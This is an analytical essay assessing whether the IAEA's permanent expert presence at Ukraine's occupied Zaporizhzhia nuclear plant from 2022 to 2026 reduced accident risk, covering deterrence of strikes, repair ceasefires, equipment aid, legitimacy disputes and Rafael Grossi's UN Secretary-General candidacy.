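On the mission's first anniversary, the IAEA (2023) said that its permanent presence at the plant had been "essential in reducing the likelihood of a nuclear accident". Grossi called it a game changer. In its brochure of September 2024, the IAEA wrote that the presence had helped to decrease the risk, but that the risk remained high.

Grossi has since made more modest claims. In January 2026 he said that technical measures had limits and the best way to ensure nuclear safety was to end the war, according to UN News' *UN watchdog warns Ukraine war remains world’s biggest threat to nuclear safety* (2026). In October he said the Agency's work at least helped maintain some stability, RIA Novosti reported.

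To support the 2023 claim, the IAEA would have to show that its staff prevented something that would otherwise have happened. An order to a gun crew to hold fire because inspectors were nearby would be good evidence. So would a dangerous fault that IAEA staff noticed before the plant's own staff did, or a repair that the armies would not have allowed without the IAEA. No such order is public, and the faults that IAEA staff have reported finding on their own were minor, such as loose screws on some diesel generators. The evidence on repairs is much better.

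### Why four years without a release prove little

Zaporizhzhia has had no radioactive release or fuel damage since the IAEA's experts arrived. But it also had none in the six months before, when reactors were running and shells were landing on the site. Chernobyl had none during its five weeks of occupation either, when no IAEA experts were there.

A single plant also gives too little data to show whether the experts reduced the risk. Suppose their presence halved the chance of an accident, from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent. The chance of no accident in the 4.26 years from 1 September 2022 to early December 2026 would be about 64 per cent (0.9^4.26) without them and about 80 per cent (0.95^4.26) with them, so a clean record is likely either way. Even at a risk of 50 per cent a year, the chance of no accident would be about one in twenty.

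Specialists disagree widely about the risk. Yuriy Sapozhnykov, who chairs a Kyiv institute that designs power plants, said colleagues had put the probability of damage to a reactor core at nearly one, compared with once in a million years of normal operation, according to Ukrinform's *Expert*. He gave no time period for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with four years without core damage. Bellona's Aleksander Nikitin wrote in 2026 that, with the reactors shut down, specialists have virtually ruled out a nuclear safety hazard, even after a long loss of outside power. Nikitin is probably closer to the truth about power cuts, but he too sees a danger in weapons damaging the plant.

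The long shutdown is the main rival explanation for the plant's safety, because the fuel gives off far less heat than it did in 2022, with or without inspectors on the site. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, estimated in *Limited ceasefire to repair high voltage line supplying Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant* (2026) that an accident would take about three weeks to develop even if the plant received no power. The containments, the generators and the staff's skill would also protect the plant without inspectors, and both armies would still have reason not to contaminate land they want to hold.

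### Deterring attacks

Direct strikes on the site did not fall until almost three months after 1 September 2022, and they came back while the experts were still there. If the experts had deterred attacks, strikes should have fallen sooner and stayed low.

| Period | IAEA team at the plant | Direct strikes on the site |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March–31 August 2022 | No | Russian assault in March, Ukrainian drone attack on Russian positions in July, shelling in August |
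| 1 September–20 November 2022 | Yes | Shelling in September, heavy shelling on 19–20 November |
| 21 November 2022–6 April 2024 | Yes | None by the IAEA's count |
| 7 April 2024–29 May 2026 | Yes | Drone strikes on 7 April 2024, then none by the IAEA's count |
| 30 May–early December 2026 | Yes | Unit 6 turbine building in May, several more reported drone strikes from August |

The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from the autumn of 2022. Within a week of the team's arrival, a Russian-appointed official reported seven impacts around the training centre, according to the North Macedonian news agency MIA. On 21 September, shelling damaged power cables for Unit 6, which had to rely on two emergency generators for 40 minutes, according to the World Nuclear Association. Heavy shelling followed in November.

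The IAEA's count of direct strikes is also narrow. Rostampour notes that the Agency described the drone strike of 30 May 2026 as the first military activity to affect the site directly since April 2024. That leaves out the cooling tower fire of August 2024, whose cause is unknown, and the shells that reportedly landed near the outside diesel store in September 2025. It also leaves out the gunfire of July 2025, which left spent cartridges near Units 5 and 6, according to UNN's *IAEA at substations*. A broader count would show shorter quiet periods, but still fewer strikes than in 2022.

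Movements of the front do not fully explain the lull, because the front at the plant has hardly moved since March 2022. But Russia withdrew from the west bank of the Dnipro around Kherson, further downstream, in November 2022, and Ukraine's attempts to land at Enerhodar seem to have ended that autumn. Gunners near the plant probably had less reason to fire after that.

The best evidence that the experts deterred attacks comes from the summer of 2023, when Ukraine launched a large offensive some 80 kilometres east of the Zaporizhzhia plant and the IAEA recorded no direct strike on the site. However, Ukraine wanted the plant back intact and Russia already held it, so both had reason to spare it even without the experts there.

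Attacks probably returned in 2026 more because cheap drones had spread than because the armies had changed how they regarded the IAEA. IAEA teams recorded more than 100 drones around Ukraine's nuclear sites in two weeks, some within two kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026). In just over a week, drones hit Zaporizhzhia's turbine building and Chernobyl's spent-fuel store while IAEA staff were living at both sites. A drone had also hit a marked IAEA vehicle on the road to Zaporizhzhia in December 2024, although its pilot may not have seen the markings.

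Castelli and Alkış (2026) take a more favourable view in *Four Years of Nuclear Piracy*, a paper for the Italian think tank Istituto Affari Internazionali. They call the presence "improvised yet vital" for documenting and deterring danger at the plant, but they do not compare attacks with and without it. The evidence for deterrence is weak. The experts may have prevented something worse, such as sustained shelling of a reactor, but there is no public sign that either army planned it.

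### Supplying trusted information

The team has clearly given the outside world more information about the plant. It has checked alarming claims, such as the 2023 reports of explosives on the reactor roofs, and passed on unwelcome facts. On the first anniversary of the mission, for example, the IAEA reported that the plant had only about a third of its pre-war maintenance staff.

Information makes an accident less likely only if someone acts on it. The clearest case is the IAEA's advice on boilers, which helped the plant cool its last hot reactor, but the managers had their own reasons to buy boilers. The operators have instruments that would show a failed pump or generator before a visiting expert noticed it. If radiation escaped, the readings the team sends to Vienna could help neighbouring countries respond, which would reduce the harm but not the chance of an accident.

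Castelli and Alkış also credit the mission with keeping people from gradually accepting the danger as normal. But later in the paper they conclude that the plant's vulnerability "has been routinised", so by their own account the mission did not prevent this.

There is strong evidence that the IAEA's presence improved the world's knowledge of the plant, but only modest evidence that this knowledge made the plant safer.

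### Brokering repairs

The IAEA's best claim to have reduced the risk is the nine local ceasefires, at least seven of which ended with a working connection. IAEA staff in the field helped make this possible. Bellona reported that in June 2026, teams watched the repairs from both banks of the Dnipro and also monitored the mine clearance, which they had not done in earlier truces.

Russia and Ukraine might have managed some repairs without the IAEA. In 2022 and 2023, outside power repeatedly came back within a day or two without any of these truces, and the two governments have exchanged thousands of prisoners through other mediators. But by 2025 the damage was often at the front, where a repair needs engineers on both sides as well as a pause in the shooting. A "messenger" between the warring parties, which Sapozhnykov complained the Agency had become, is very useful for repairing a power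 line across a front.

The September 2026 truce shows how much difference a repair could make. The plant had little more than a week's diesel left, and if it had run out, an accident would have taken about another three weeks to develop, by the Dutch estimate. The truce removed a danger that was roughly a month away, and other help might have arrived before then. This is still good evidence that the IAEA reduced the risk, and better than the evidence for anything else it did. But part of the credit belongs to Grossi's diplomacy, which he could have carried on without a team living at the plant.

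### Delivering equipment

Ukraine tells the IAEA what equipment it needs, and other governments donate the equipment or pay for it. By September 2024, 30 member states and the EU had contributed to the wider assistance programme, China among them. The number of deliveries has grown quickly:

| Date | Total deliveries since February 2022 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | 22 | Not known |
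| September 2024 | 59 | More than €10 million |
| February 2026 | More than 200 | Not known |

The pace rose from about one delivery a month in the first 18 months to three a month in the next year, and then to about eight. (The 2024 brochure also gives a total of 61, probably because the two figures have different cut-off dates.) The deliveries up to September 2024 included more than 180,000 items of protective equipment, more than 240,000 doses of iodine to protect the thyroid after a release, and 200 devices for measuring radiation and contamination. Another €8 million worth was due, including two ambulances and a mobile laboratory.

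None of this seems to have reached Zaporizhzhia. The brochure has no breakdown by site, but the power plants it names as recipients are all under Ukrainian control. Rivne received gas analysers and radiation meters, and South Ukraine received a spectrometer. The medical programme covered staff at Rivne, South Ukraine, Khmelnytskyy and Chernobyl, but not Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine makes the requests, and it is very unlikely to ask for a delivery to Rosatom.

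The assistance to the three working plants may do more for safety than anything the IAEA could send to Zaporizhzhia, because they have nine reactors, and a running reactor's fuel can overheat within hours if cooling fails. The Agency's inspections of substations also help. *IAEA Mission Assesses Key Ukrainian Substations for Nuclear Safety Risks* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, says that experts on the 2025 mission identified further needs for technical assistance and reported significant progress with repairs at places they had visited before.

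However, the €10 million delivered by September 2024 is only about 2 per cent of the expected cost of repairing Chernobyl's arch. Ukraine's grid operator and other donors have done most of the work on the grid. Much of the equipment would help staff respond to an accident rather than prevent one. The programme probably reduced the risk of an accident slightly at plants under Ukrainian control and had no effect at Zaporizhzhia.

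### Raising the political cost of recklessness

An army may behave more carefully if it expects independent witnesses to report what it does. Russia cares about its reputation at the IAEA. It regularly sends the member states circulars about reported attacks on the plant, and it has let the experts stay for more than four years even though they publish findings it dislikes.

The Russian trucks in the turbine halls are a good test of this idea, because Russia could easily have parked them elsewhere. The IAEA reported that military trucks were still in the turbine hall of Unit 1 a year after it recommended that Russia remove them. According to Bellona, the team was still seeing armed personnel and armoured personnel carriers on the site in the first half of 2026.

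Governments could also condemn Russia without the team. The Board passed its first resolution six months before the experts arrived, and much of the later criticism rests on Ukraine's evidence. When the IAEA reports an attack without naming the attacker, it does little political damage to whichever army was responsible. The evidence that publicity restrained either side is therefore weak. Publicity might have made a more drastic step politically harder, such as restarting a reactor during the war, but Russia had practical reasons not to do that.

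### Does the mission legitimise the occupation?

Ukraine now objects more to how Grossi deals with Russia than to the mission itself. When a team travelled through occupied territory in March 2025, its Foreign Ministry called the journey a result of "Russian blackmail", according to Ukrinform's *IAEA rotates staff at Zaporizhzhia NPP via Russian-occupied territory*. After Grossi described the plant's management as professional, Ukraine's envoy in Vienna, Yurii Vitrenko, accused the Agency's leaders of siding with Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges IAEA leadership not to side with Russia*. Later, when Grossi attended celebrations organised by Rosatom, Kyiv warned that such appearances risked "whitewashing its crimes", The Kyiv Independent reported.

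Russia does use its contacts with the IAEA. Odusanvo (2024) gives an example in *IAEA at the Zaporizhzhya NPP*, an analysis for the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. After Grossi visited the Kursk nuclear plant in Russia in the summer of 2024, Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, claimed to have agreed with the IAEA on an immediate response at both Kursk and Zaporizhzhia, as if both plants were Russian.

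Ukrinform's *IAEA rotatation at ZNPP done via Russian-controlled territory for security reasons* reports that Grossi cited his experts' safety as a reason for the route and said he had been in contact with the Ukrainian authorities about it. He also said that critics had warned in 2022 that any IAEA involvement could legitimise the occupation. In an interview, he described the plant as Ukrainian property under Russian management and called this "the reality", according to Ukrinform's *Clear to IAEA that ZNPP belongs to Ukraine*.

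The General Conference's resolutions answer the charge that the mission strengthens Russia's claim to the plant better than anything Grossi has said. In September 2023 the Conference fully supported the team's presence and called for Russia's withdrawal in the same text (IAEA, 2025). Zelenskyy took the same position in April 2026, when he told Grossi that legitimising Russia's presence at the plant was unacceptable and the two agreed that the missions should continue (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). If the mission strengthened Russia's claim, Ukraine would have good reason to stop supporting it.

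That defence applies to the experts at the plant, but not to everything Grossi does. He needs to meet Likhachev to arrange rotations and repairs, but it is harder to see why he needed to attend a Rosatom celebration.

The mission also leaves the occupation in place. In *Peace Negotiations and Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that the plant will remain a growing radiological threat for as long as Russia holds it.

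### Do restricted inspectors give false assurance?

People may assume that a plant with international inspectors is safe, even if the inspectors cannot see all of it. Odusanvo goes too far in arguing that Russia's restrictions make even the IAEA's radiation monitoring questionable. A large release would spread well beyond any closed room, and the team had made more than 100 rounds with its own detectors by September 2024. The restrictions matter much more when inspectors look for hidden weapons or check spare parts and staffing.

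The sharpest dispute was over staffing. In April 2026 Grossi said the plant had adequate staff for nuclear safety, despite a lack of licensed specialists, The Kyiv Independent reported. Shaun Burnie of Greenpeace called Grossi's statements dangerous and said they signalled to Moscow that Rosatom's control was legitimate and had no safety implications.

Grossi expressed more confidence than the evidence justified, because his team cannot fully check the operators' qualifications and guards sometimes discourage operators from speaking freely. His remark is defensible if he meant only that there were enough people to keep six cold reactors cool.

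The Agency's written reports are more careful. After its experts inspected the roofs of Units 3 and 4 in August 2023, they expected to see the other four, but the plant refused them access. The IAEA announced the refusal within days. In June 2026 the IAEA told the Board that it had seen no heavy weapons but could not confirm their absence without better access. These reports would not reassure a reader, so the objection applies more to the short public statements, which reach far more people and often leave out what the team could not see.

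### Does even-handed language blur responsibility?

The IAEA's 2024 brochure described the drone attacks of April 2024 as the first observed violation of the Five Principles since May 2023. Odusanvo found this incomprehensible, because Russian troops and military equipment had been at the plant throughout.

The IAEA's wording depends on a narrow reading of the principles, which ban only heavy weapons and soldiers who could attack from the plant. But the team had found Russian mines between the plant's fences in July 2023, and the plant had lost all outside power that December. Calling the April 2024 attack the first observed violation made the previous ten months sound much better than they were. It also meant that the first recorded violation was an attack on the plant that Russia blamed on Ukraine, rather than something the occupying army had done.

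The IAEA defends itself by saying it can work at the plant only if both governments tolerate it. *The IAEA Must Do More To Stand Up to Russia's Attacks* (Digges, 2024), which presents Bellona's views, accepts that the Agency's diplomatic standing gives it access but argues that its reliance on member states' consent limits its criticism. Neutrality has won the Agency little goodwill. Russia has at times accused the inspectors of espionage, and Ukraine says they underreport urgent problems.

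Digges suggests splitting the Agency in two, so that the body overseeing safety would no longer promote nuclear power. The safety body might then criticize more boldly, but the split would not help much at Zaporizhzhia, where that body would still need Russia's permission to enter.

Even-handed language blurs responsibility, but it is often reasonable for the IAEA to accept that in return for access. It didn't need to in the brochure, because it could have listed the troops, mines and power losses without saying who had fired at what.

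### Did Grossi's candidacy affect his independence?

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025. The General Assembly had asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. Grossi replied that he had considered doing so but had to continue, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). Another candidate, Rebeca Grynspan, announced that she would step down as head of the UN's trade agency.

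The concern about Zaporizhzhia is that Grossi had a personal reason not to anger Russia, which can veto any candidate for UN Secretary-General. A former UN official told PassBlue that Moscow might tell him to "back off" after a new incident at the plant, and that an acting head of the Agency could resist such pressure more easily. Sam Daws, who once worked in Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, disagreed, calling Grossi a neutral and steady civil servant with a clear public record.

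That record offers little proof of pressure. The IAEA's regular updates stopped explicitly calling the plant Ukrainian during the campaign, as a critic would expect. But its June 2026 report to the Board still called it Ukrainian, and Russia called the next report biased. In July, Grossi condemned the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer, relying on Russian information. According to razomua.media's *Grossi Condemns Death of Collaborator at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant*, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry called the affair a Russian attempt to increase the pressure on him. Grossi had condemned unattributed attacks in similar terms before he was a candidate, so his reaction is weak evidence that the pressure worked.

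By 4 December, the Security Council had not chosen Grossi or anyone else as UN secretary-general. In its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Grossi received seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballot was secret, so it is not public whether Russia was among the three.

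The candidacy gave Grossi another interest that has received less attention. He has said that his bid grew out of his work in places such as Zaporizhzhia, according to Argentina Reports' *Argentina’s Rafael Grossi ranks behind other Latin American leaders*. An accident there would have badly damaged his campaign, so he had a strong reason to work hard on the ceasefires, and also a reason to present the mission as a success. He first called it a game changer in 2023, long before his nomination, but independent evidence deserves more weight than his own.
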